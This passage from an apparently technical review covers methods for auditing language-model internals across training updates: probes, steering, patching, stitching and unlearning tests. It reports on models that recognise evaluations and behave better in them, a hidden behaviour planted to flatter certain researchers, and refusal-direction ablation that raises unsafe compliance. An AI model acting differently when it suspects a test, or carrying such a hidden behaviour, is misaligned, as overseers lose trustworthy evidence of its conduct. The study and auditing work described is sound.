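The training data was only partly matched, though Nguyen and colleagues describe it as matched. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 benign prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 safety prompts with paired answers. Some of ORPO's effect may therefore come from its data. The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is less affected by this problem, and it also shows the larger internal difference.

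These results are compatible with those from OLMo-2. A refusal direction can stay almost unchanged through several later training stages, even if another model trained from the same base acquires a different one. If a developer changes its SFT recipe and retrains from the base model, an auditor should treat the refusal direction as new until a test shows otherwise.

### Evaluation awareness inside OLMo 3

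If a model recognises a safety test and behaves better because of it, the test result is weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tracked evaluation awareness through four stages of OLMo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. It derived a direction for the concept from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. The study then tested whether this direction could separate real user conversations from prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

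It could do so to some extent even in the base models. Separation improved after SFT and then changed little. Based on the cosines given earlier, the direction turned about 44° at SFT in the smaller model and 34° in the larger, while the directions from the three post-trained stages were less than 4° apart.

The large turn at SFT may not be specific to evaluation awareness, because Tsatsos's control directions turned about as far as the harmfulness direction did. Measuring unrelated directions in the same OLMo checkpoints would show how much of the turn is general drift.

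The direction may also represent more than evaluation awareness. Conversations with real users differ from MASK prompts in topic, style and length, so a probe could separate them without detecting a test. The 16 training pairs reduce this risk because they differ only in the words that signal an evaluation. But at several layers of the OLMo models the AUC fell below 0.5, so the direction ranked the prompts in the wrong order more often than not. An auditor should therefore also test the direction on realistic evaluations and real requests for the same tasks.

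### What the models say about being tested

In the same study, GPT-5.4 read the models' answers to 1,000 MASK prompts and judged whether they showed awareness of being evaluated. The table gives the share of answers with any sign of this awareness, though most of the signs were weak or ambiguous. "Final" is the reasoning model that the last stage produced.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
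| OLMo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

In the larger model, the share nearly doubled between SFT and the final stage, while the direction barely changed. A direction can therefore persist even when the model's outputs change substantially.

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, examined more checkpoints but looked only at the models' written reasoning. They gave each checkpoint 444 harmful requests, eight times each, and counted how often the model's reasoning raised the possibility that the request was a test. The rate was about 1.2% of reasoning texts at the end of pretraining. It rose greatly during SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and rose again during RLVR, by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

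The training data explains part of this pattern. Bharadwaj and Kirk found 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both the SFT and DPO data. The SFT answers to them, written by DeepSeek-R1, mentioned a possible test 21% of the time, compared with 8% for the preferred DPO answers and 1.6% for the rejected ones. DPO could reduce such remarks even though they are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, because most preferred answers contain none and the model was probably making them more often after SFT than the preferred answers do.

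The rise during RLVR is harder to explain because the developers didn't release the model's answers from that stage. But longer RLVR training seems to be responsible. OLMo 3.1 32B, which differs from OLMo 3 32B only in having about three more weeks of RLVR, mentions being tested roughly twice as often.

For DPO in the 32B model, one study found a slight rise in evaluation awareness and the other a sharp fall. The studies used different prompts and gave the judge different instructions. MASK prompts pressure a model to lie, whereas Bharadwaj and Kirk's prompts are requests for harmful help. A rate of evaluation awareness therefore means little without the prompts used to measure it.

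The probe's score was a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test on an individual prompt. Across six models, including OLMo 3, the rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 at every layer. Even the highest correlation, from Qwen3-32B, was limited by how few of that model's answers showed any awareness. Only 5.3% did, so a probe that ranked all of them first would still reach a correlation of only about 0.39. The measured correlation is therefore equivalent to an AUC of roughly 0.74, which is not negligible. However, random directions reached a correlation of 0.13, or an AUC of about 0.67, so little of the link is specific to the evaluation-awareness direction.

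Steering along the direction made the models mention tests more often, and it had some effect even in the base models. The effect grew at every stage only in the 7B model. In the 32B model, it was largest in the base model, shrank after SFT and grew again at the end. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* nevertheless reports in its summary that the effect grew at every stage.

### Audits by the developers

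The Transformer article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. The researchers found features that seemed to represent artificial or test-like situations, which fired on emails designed to lure the model into blackmail. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of evaluations "grew more salient during training".

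When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The features therefore accounted for some of its good behaviour in tests, but not for all of its improvement over those models.

This result is compatible with the stable direction in OLMo 3. Anthropic was describing how prominent the recognition became, while the OLMo cosines compare directions. A feature can fire more strongly at every stage while its direction stays the same. An auditor who wants to track evaluation awareness should therefore record both the cosine and the firing strength on a fixed set of prompts.

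In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic added unsupervised model diffing, monitoring of selected features, and tests that inhibit the internal representations of evaluation awareness. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which reports that the model's verbalized evaluation awareness rose during training to about the level of Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure.

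Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour were modest. Claude Mythos 5 also showed significant awareness of being tested or graded, which it did not always put into words. Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that the model represented some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

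Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons, because Anthropic does not publish its intermediate checkpoints. Tests that outsiders run themselves can also become unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* recounts that an outside evaluator declined to judge one Anthropic model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being evaluated.

### Persona features before and after misalignment

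*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the GPT-4o study described earlier, is the best-known attempt to track misalignment through a fine-tune. Of the "misaligned persona" features that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found, the one for a toxic persona most strongly controlled the malicious answers, and its activity helped predict which fine-tuned models would give them.

These features were probably not new, because the dictionary came from the model before its harmful fine-tuning. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, steering a single feature was enough to make the original model give harmful answers, which supports this reading. In both cases, fine-tuning seems mainly to have increased the activity of something the model already represented. An auditor who finds a persona feature in an ordinary model has therefore found a way the model could become misaligned, but this isn't evidence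 that it already is.

Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by fine-tuning the misaligned model on just a few hundred benign examples. But good answers alone don't show that the feature has returned to its original level. An auditor could check this by running the same prompts through the original, misaligned and repaired models and comparing how strongly the feature activates. If it still activates strongly in the repaired model, another small fine-tune might bring the misalignment back.

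Training to repair a model can also change the direction that represents the concept an auditor is tracking. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against continuously updated harmfulness probes rotated the probe's direction by up to about 90°, but refit probes could still detect harmfulness about as well as before.

### A tool-use feature from reinforcement learning

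Developers usually track capabilities between versions by comparing test scores. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for example, reports that the new model scored 0.89 on one long virology task, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.85. On virology questions with images, the new model scored 39.7% and Opus 4.1 scored 42.9%. Because the new model performed similarly to models that already had stricter safeguards, Anthropic gave it the same ones. Such scores show that a capability is about as strong as before, but not whether the same internal features produce it.

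*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* looked for those features by comparing Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools, such as a function that splits a list. On 100 test prompts, the trained model named a correct tool 19% of the time, and the base model never did.

The study used dedicated-feature crosscoders, which reserve some features for each model. At layer 13, strengthening one feature reserved for the trained model raised the share of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82). Strengthening all seven candidate features did no better. In an ordinary crosscoder, the best single feature added 47.5 points, and reaching the maximum of 70 took 33 features. A single reserved feature also had a strong effect at seven of the nine layers tested.

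The figure of 65 points is probably too high, because it is the best result from many combinations of features and strengths, each tested on only 40 prompts, and the study didn't repeat it on new ones. The feature is also narrower than "tool use". It fires on the markers around a tool call and its response, so strengthening it may mainly get the model to use the right format. The paper acknowledges that it measured how readily the model makes tool calls. It did not test how well the base model could make them with a carefully written prompt.

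The reserved features did not contain the whole capability either. Replacing the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions made the model start naming correct tools 6.8% of the time, although it never produced a valid call. Some of the information about tools was therefore presumably in the shared features. But the reconstructions also raised the trained model's score from 19% to 50%. Accurate reconstructions should have left that score unchanged, so the crosscoder was evidently altering the model's behaviour as well as describing it.

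The study could not establish whether reserving features reduces this leakage. The base model gained an average of 8.9 points across 12 ordinary crosscoders and 6.1 points across 36 dedicated-feature ones. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if the two designs leaked equally (p = 0.12).

### Six ways of training on preferences

Developers can also choose among many algorithms for the preference and reinforcement learning stages. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to small Llama, Qwen and SmolLM models. They then trained new probes on each resulting model to identify the better of two answers, and used crosscoders to see how the features had changed. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't need the starting model's probabilities,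 and KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

| Algorithm | How well a refit probe reads the preference | What happened to the features |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Better | Mostly shared, and still useful to the probe |
| GRPO | Better | A few features responded strongly |
| PPO, SimPO | About the same | Little change |
| DPO | Worse in Llama and Qwen | Many shared features turned |
| ORPO | Worse in Llama and Qwen | Many shared features weakened |

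The ORPO results need particular caution. ORPO cut the Llama model's score on a general conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12 and the Qwen model's from 7.35 to 5.41. A probe may have read preferences less well because training had damaged these models overall.

The evidence from individual features is weaker still. Sinha and colleagues follow a Llama feature numbered 15132, even though they describe dictionaries of only 4,096 features. They also report that ORPO reduced the typical activation of a Qwen feature by 400%, which is impossible for a feature whose activation can't fall below zero.

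The experiment started with instruction-tuned models, so it measures how further training changes an existing assistant. It also doesn't show that each algorithm has a fixed effect. DPO rotated many features in this experiment, but it barely moved the evaluation-awareness direction in OLMo 3. An auditor who learns that a developer has switched from DPO to GRPO has good reason to repeat the measurements, but can't predict from the algorithm alone which concepts will have moved.

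## Testing whether the concept still drives behaviour

A probe can still detect a concept after an update even if the new model no longer uses it, because probes also pick up patterns that later layers don't use. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found such a pattern in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that carries information between tokens in a running memory instead of using attention. A probe could read harmfulness almost perfectly from the step size, a quantity that controls how much each token writes to the memory. But when they held the step size constant, the model's refusals didn't change.

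### The best probe is not the best steering vector

Even when a model uses a concept, the direction that best detects it may not be the one that changes behaviour most. Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones only in the first of two coordinates, and the coordinates have equal variance and a noise correlation of 0.9. The best linear probe is (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels much of the noise in the first. Scaled to length 1, this is (0.74, −0.67), so much of a steering push along it goes into the second coordinate, which is unrelated to harmfulness. A push along the difference of averages, (1, 0), changes only the first coordinate.

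*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of directions between these two extremes in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well.

The causal effect of a probe's direction also depends on where the auditor fits the probe. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), refitting a probe on activations before normalisation halved its causal effect without changing its accuracy. A weak effect from a probe's direction is therefore poor evidence that the model has stopped using the concept. The difference of averages is usually a better first choice for steering.

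### Steering both models at equal strength

The causal test that takes the least compute is to steer or ablate the matched direction in both models and compare the changes in behaviour. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to users with suicidal thoughts, removes the direction after every layer and at every token position, but adds it at only one layer. It also tests both interventions with random directions of the same length.

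The same push can be small in one model and disruptive in another, so the auditor needs a common scale. Sadeghi and Becker set the push as a percentage of the activation's length, but a suitable percentage was 10% in Llama and Qwen and only 1% in Gemma. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) instead measures the push in standard deviations of the activations along the direction, calculated within each class of examples.

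A third scale is the side effect on unrelated text. For each neutral sentence, Sadeghi and Becker compare the next-token probabilities without steering, p₀, and with it, p₁:

K = average of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)

The sum covers all possible next tokens, and K is zero if steering changes nothing. Comparing two models at the steering strengths that give the same K prevents one from looking more responsive only because steering disrupted it more. Steering may still disrupt the two models by different amounts on the task itself.

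### Patching activations and stitching layers

Activation patching requires running both checkpoints on the same prompt. The auditor stores one checkpoint's activations after a chosen layer, overwrites the other's at selected token positions, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The first checkpoint is the donor and the second the recipient. The share of their difference that the patch transfers is

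(patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

In one of Laubrock's experiments, the recipient scored 0.34 and the donor 3.09. The patched model scored 2.59, so the patch transferred 82% of the difference (2.25 of 2.75).

Stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other. Within a lineage, it is equivalent to patching every position at one layer, and it needs no map because the checkpoints share axes. Laubrock's stitched models still produced fluent text.

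Model stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. If the models were trained separately, the join needs a learned map between their activations, so this test takes the most work. Stitching can also damage the model. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined the lower layers of Gemma 2 2B to the upper layers of Gemma 2 9B. The stitched model had a prediction loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model and 2.36 for the 9B model. A change in behaviour after stitching may therefore come from this general damage instead of the concept.

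### Answers that ignore readable information

Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock scored the answers by the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human" and reported the separation d, which is converted to AUC below using the earlier formula, AUC = Φ(d/√2).

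The median probe reached an AUC of 0.83 on short chat messages, 0.97 on newspaper articles and above 0.99 on textbook summaries. The models' answers often scored near or below 0.5. The post-trained Qwen3 8B scored 0.24 on the newspaper articles, so it usually gave human texts a higher "AI" score than AI texts. A general bias towards answering "human" would not change the AUC, so it could not cause this.

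Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average loss was equivalent to a fall in AUC from 0.50 to 0.41. But these probes may not detect a general concept of authorship. Simple word counts separated the texts at least as well, and a probe trained on the newspaper articles ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. The models may have used cues that suit one kind of text when judging another, rather than misreading a single authorship direction.

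Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", gave a clearer result. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in all the models, but the OLMo 2 base model's answers scored only 0.71 and the Apertus base model's only 0.27. After post-training, both scored at least 0.98, an improvement that the probes alone would not have shown. The two Gemma 3 models also improved, though their base versions seldom gave either of the expected answer words. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered almost perfectly before post-training.

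### Changed representation or changed readout

Post-training could correct these answers by changing how the model represents the statement or how it uses that representation to answer. Patching the post-trained model's activations into the base model at different token positions distinguishes the two. If patching at the statement's tokens improves the base model's answers, post-training has changed the representation in a way that the base model's upper layers can already use. If only patching at later tokens improves them, post-training has changed how the model uses the representation, at least from the patched layer onwards.

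The table shows how much of the repair each set of positions transferred to the base model.

| Model | Statement tokens, best layer | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 82% (layer 12 of 32) | 97% (layer 16) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% (layer 12 of 48) | 100% (layer 20) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23% (layer 14 of 32) | 96% (layer 10) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% (layer 11 of 34) | 97% (layer 20) |

In OLMo 2, post-training mainly changed the representation of the statement. The result was similar when Laubrock put the statement before the question, so the statement's activations could not depend on the question. In Apertus, most of the repair first appeared at the later tokens.

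Patching activations from the post-trained model into the base model can give different results from patching in the other direction. In Gemma 3 4B, the post-trained model's statement activations repaired little in the base model, but the base model's statement activations removed almost all of the repair in the post-trained model. An auditor should therefore test both directions.

For the authorship judgments, patching activations at the text tokens at layer 16 of OLMo 2 and Apertus transferred none of the difference, while patching those at later tokens transferred all of it. By that layer, activations at the later tokens already contain information from the text. In the lower layers of Apertus, patching the text tokens did transfer part of the difference. A patch shows where the difference is at a given layer, but not which computation produced it.

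Stitching located the repair of negation in layers 9 to 16 and the change in authorship judgments mainly in earlier layers. A hybrid with the first eight layers of the post-trained Apertus and the remaining layers of the base model had an AUC of 0.36 on textbook summaries, lower than both the base model (0.62) and the post-trained model (0.49). Six of 18 Apertus hybrids scored reliably outside the range of the two original models, compared with none of 14 on a control task about facts. However, scores on the control task were far from chance, and small disturbances matter less at such scores. Stitching therefore shows which layers' weights can carry a difference, but doesn't prove that the difference arises there.

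Probes gave similar evidence on authorship. At the text tokens, probes transferred between the base and post-trained models lost at most 0.15 in d on average at any depth. At the final token, where the answer forms, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. Running the frozen probe at both positions takes little compute and can help decide where to patch.

Laubrock also changed the readout deliberately by fine-tuning OLMo 2 with about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. This raised the AUC of its answers on the separate newspaper articles to 0.94, compared with 0.48 when the training data contained no such labels. On chat messages, the same labels lowered the AUC from 0.51 to 0.34. The probes at the text tokens hardly changed, so a small amount of training can redirect a judgment while the information behind it stays readable.

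### Carrying steering vectors between models

An auditor can also test whether a direction from one model changes behaviour in another. If the models were trained separately, the steering vector and the probe may need different maps. If M maps old activations to new ones, a steering vector v becomes Mv. If N maps new activations back to old ones, the old probe w scores a new activation y as w·(Ny), so the equivalent probe in the new model is Nᵀw. When the map is a rotation between spaces of equal width, the two rules give the same result.

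Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text and used them to carry probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment over to a new model. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the new model's own probes. The carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own steering vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about these concepts less well than neutral text.

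Oozeer and colleagues showed in 2025 that learned maps can carry safety interventions from smaller models to larger ones. Chen and colleagues then used their Gemma maps to make a model reply in another language without being told to. Transferred vectors worked almost as well as the model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. They were less effective for instructions about answer format.

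Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, transferred a direction for unsafe tool use from smaller models to larger ones in the same families. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of responses that proposed a harmful tool call.

| Larger model | Carried direction | Model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.5 | 76.8 |

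The carried Llama direction had half the multiplier of the model's own direction, so the comparison is not always at equal strength. But the results vary too much for an auditor to treat one successful transfer as evidence that the next will work.

Some failures may come from pairing the wrong layers. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) let each layer correspond to a mixture of layers in the other model. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, this suppressed refusals more effectively than pairing layers by relative depth. A weak effect at one matched layer, or a high exclusivity score based on one, could therefore mean that the concept is spread over several layers.

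Bosco and Srinivasan used a rotation to transfer a refusal direction between models with different architectures. They then removed the direction from the target model and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| New model | Before | Carried direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
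| Zamba2, state-space output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

All four carried directions came from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave 41.5%, about the same as removing the carried one. The RWKV-6 result is less convincing because removing a random direction also had a large effect.

### Objections and controls

Steering may push activations to values that never occur in normal use, and the resulting behaviour is then weak evidence of how the model normally behaves. One steering method that Bosco and Srinivasan tested on Falcon-Mamba appeared to raise the attack success rate to 100%, but only about 10% of the replies were coherent. The automated judge had counted repetitive nonsense as compliance. Auditors can guard against this by reading the outputs and using small pushes. Laubrock also recorded how many steered activations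 stayed between the 1st and 99th percentiles of normal activations along the steering direction.

Steering in both directions is another useful check. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushing either way along a correctness direction had similar effects, which suggests that the size of the push mattered more than its direction. A comparison with the unsteered model is equally necessary. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found high compliance after ablating refusal directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik, but compliance in those languages had been about as high before.

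A flexible map may reconstruct the new model's own refusal direction from the examples used to fit it, instead of carrying over the old model's. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore repeated the test with a rotation, which cannot reshape the space. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the AUC of the carried-over harm probe fell from 1.00 to 0.33. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their map on neutral text, which also keeps examples of the concept out of the fitting data.

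Random directions can be too weak a control, since many of them barely affect the activations' main axes of variation. In Llama-3.1-70B, random directions changed the rate of harmful tool calls by at most 1.6 points. But a direction computed from shuffled labels raised it by 46.5 points, more than the 27.5 from the carried direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect came from the intended concept. Laubrock used stricter controls, drawing random directions from the main axes of variation and from differences between random halves of each class.

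Backup mechanisms can hide the effect of an ablation. Later layers may recover the behaviour by another route, so a null result is weak evidence that the model did not use the concept. The auditor should ablate the direction at every layer, remove all the features the concept may have split into, and refit probes downstream to check whether the concept becomes readable again. Adding the direction is also useful, because it can change behaviour even when a backup would mask the effect of removing it.

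A direction may change behaviour without being the one the model normally uses, which is the hardest objection to answer. It matters because Venkatesh and Kurapath found very different steering vectors with similar effects. Laubrock compared the truth direction with the direction along which the model's unsteered answers varied. For negated statements, the two coincided in the OLMo 2 and Apertus models after supervised fine-tuning, but not in their base models. Patching adds evidence because it inserts activations that a real checkpoint produced on the same prompt, but the patched combination may be one that neither model would produce.

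### An invented dose-response test

In this invented example, an old model and its update each refuse 40% of a set of borderline requests. Harmfulness probes refit on each model both have an AUC of 0.97. The auditor steers each model along its own difference-of-means direction, after checking that a push of 2 standard deviations (SD) has the same side effect on neutral text in both. The table gives refusal rates, along with the range of rates for 50 random directions drawn from each model's main axes of variation.

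| Push | Old model | Old, random | New model | New, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 SD | 9% | 35–45% | 34% | 31–48% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| +2 SD | 83% | 36–46% | 48% | 32–49% |
| +6 SD | 98% | 34–58% | 91% | 61–94% |

Half the difference between the refusal rates at +2 and −2 SD is 37 points in the old model and 7 in the new one. The old model's result is far outside the range for random directions, while the new model's is within it. At +6 SD the two models look similar, but random directions work about as well in the new model, and only 15% of its steered activations are within the normal range. An auditor who tested only at +6 SD would wrongly report that the concept still drives refusal in the new model.

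The ablation results are consistent with those from the smaller pushes. On clearly harmful requests, ablation cuts refusals from 96% to 14% in the old model, but only from 95% to 92% in the new one. Of the verdicts defined earlier, "readable but no longer used" fits best, but only for this direction. The new model still refuses, so it may use several directions or a backup mechanism. Patching the old model's activations into the new one, first at the request's tokens and then at the later ones, would help show where the two models began to differ.

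## Testing a claim that a concept or capability has vanished

One successful probe or steering experiment can show that a model still has a concept, but a single failure can't show that the concept has vanished, because researchers may have searched in the wrong place. Suppose a deception feature fired on 200 test prompts in an old model but fires on none of them in its successor. This result has at least six possible explanations.

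| What happened to the concept | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| It moved to another direction | A refit probe |
| It split into several features | A refit probe, or the combined firing of related features |
| It weakened | The feature's raw response, before the dictionary drops weak features |
| It became non-linear | A small neural network used as a probe |
| It fires only on inputs the auditor didn't test | A wider range of prompts |
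| It is gone | Nothing directly, only the failure of all the other tests |

Flaws in the dictionary can also make a concept seem to vanish. Latent Decoupling, for example, makes a shared concept look like one that vanished and another that appeared. The tests below run roughly from least to most demanding, so an auditor can stop at the first one that finds the concept.

### Trying more prompts

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) trained hidden behaviours into models to measure how well auditing tools find them. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, so an auditor whose prompts never mention Anthropic would see nothing unusual. An AI agent with ordinary chat access rarely found this behaviour, and tools that read or edit activations didn't help. Another tool made the model write the user's messages as well as its own.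 The users the model invented claimed to work at Anthropic, and with this clue the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Recall of knowledge can be just as sensitive to the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods and found that emphasising the relevant keywords in a prompt brought back much of the supposedly removed knowledge. An auditor should therefore vary the language, the question format and the apparent user before concluding that a feature is inactive.

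### Refitting probes at every layer

A model can stop giving an answer that its activations still contain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer of unlearned models to produce the "forgotten" answers, then tested the decoders on held-out questions. They recovered sensitive content, which suggests that the unlearning methods mostly kept the knowledge from affecting the output instead of erasing it. An auditor who checked only the layer where the knowledge was found before unlearning could miss what remains, as can happen with probes after routine updates.

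Even if probes fail at every layer, the knowledge may still be in the weights, because a probe reads only what the model computes for a given prompt. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point to models treated with RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text. Probes on these models don't reach high accuracy, yet jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) can still extract the knowledge.

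A successful probe can also mislead. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text from which they had removed medical content. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. But a linear probe could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in unfiltered ones, probably because it was separating unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Probes that had to separate neurology from infectious disease did worse on the filtered models. An auditor testing for a capability should therefore choose labels that require the knowledge itself, not just recognition of the topic.

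### Faded, overwritten or no longer read

When a model loses an ability during further training, the representation may be damaged, or later layers may have stopped reading it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, separate these cases using a feature's allocated capacity, a measure of how cleanly a layer represents it:

C = (p·p)² / Σ(p·q)²

Here p is the feature's vector, and its length shows how strongly the layer represents the feature. The sum runs over every feature vector q in the layer, including p. C is 1 if p is perpendicular to all the others, and falls as they interfere with it.

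Suppose a layer has two features, p = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8). The capacity of p is 1 / (1 + 0.36), or 0.74. Further training could then do one of three things:

- **Fading.** If p shrinks to (0.5, 0), its capacity falls to 0.41.
- **Overwriting.** If p turns towards q and becomes (0.8, 0.6), its capacity falls to 0.52. Masip and colleagues call this overlap.
- **Loss of readout.** If both vectors make a quarter turn, the capacity of p stays at 0.74. But p is now (0, 1), so a later layer that still reads along (1, 0) gets nothing from it.

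Updating the later layers can fix a lost readout, but it can't restore lost capacity.

Masip and colleagues applied this framework to an image model that learned five tasks in turn, each with two classes of images. The model's accuracy on earlier tasks fell as it learned new ones. They used a crosscoder trained on the model's state after each task to find the five most important features for every task. Interference between features changed little, which is evidence against overwriting. They then built a new output layer that read the features along their current directions. If the features had only gone unread, this would have restored the old accuracy. It did so for the first task but barely helped on the others, so fading is the most likely explanation for most of the loss.

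The experiment was small, and a variant of it showed more overlap. A crosscoder trained with another seed might have picked out different features. But an auditor can use the same reasoning on a language model. If the behaviour has gone but a refit probe works as well as before, the model probably still represents the concept but no longer uses it. If probes have weakened at every layer, the concept has more likely faded or been overwritten. A feature can also fade while a backup mechanism keeps the behaviour going, so the auditor has to test both the feature and the behaviour.

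### Comparing with a model that never learned it

To interpret a low score, an auditor needs to know what a model without the capability would score. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

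Their study also provides the comparison models, which they trained from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary text, and the others on text with documents related to biological threats filtered out. The models trained on filtered text show how a model behaves when it has hardly seen that material.

The comparison matters even more when a test involves retraining, because retraining can teach a capability as well as uncover it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers that had never seen one of their classes. On CIFAR-10, one relearning attack raised their accuracy on that class from 0% to between 20% and 89%. An unlearned model that recovers to 60% accuracy may therefore have retained no knowledge of the class.

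Outsiders can rarely afford to pretrain a comparison model. If the concept first appeared in a fine-tune, as a planted backdoor does, they can use the parent model instead. There may be no good comparison model for deception. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on a small set of documents.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

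By 2024, several studies had shown that brief fine-tuning could bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, but it was often unclear whether the fine-tuning had uncovered the knowledge or taught it again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using independent facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They divided questions about these facts into five groups of 157, made a model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal the date of another, so any recovery on the fifth group must come from knowledge still in the weights.

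They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both accuracies measured after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods, provided that the unlearning had not badly damaged other abilities.

This ratio doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60%, the unlearned model 53%, and a model that never learned the facts 25%. The unlearned model's recovery rate is 88%, but the rate for the model that never learned the facts is 42%. Subtracting that model's score from the other two scores gives a corrected rate of (53 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 80%.

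Deeb and Roger also checked the test on absent knowledge and on hidden knowledge. A model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% on them after retraining. They then hid knowledge by teaching birthdays to the lower half of a model's layers and training the upper half to suppress them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, although it might fail if each fact were hidden in a different place.

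### Measuring how much retraining it takes

For skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts, researchers measure how much text on the subject a model needs before it matches one trained on unfiltered data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured this for biology in a 254-million-parameter model, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured it for medicine in models of up to about a billion parameters. The table gives the number of tokens needed, using *DETER*'s largest model for the medicine results.

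| How the developer limited the knowledge | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million | 0.15 million (on an already filtered model) |
| Filtering documents before training | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Confining it to certain weights, then deleting them | 92 million | – |
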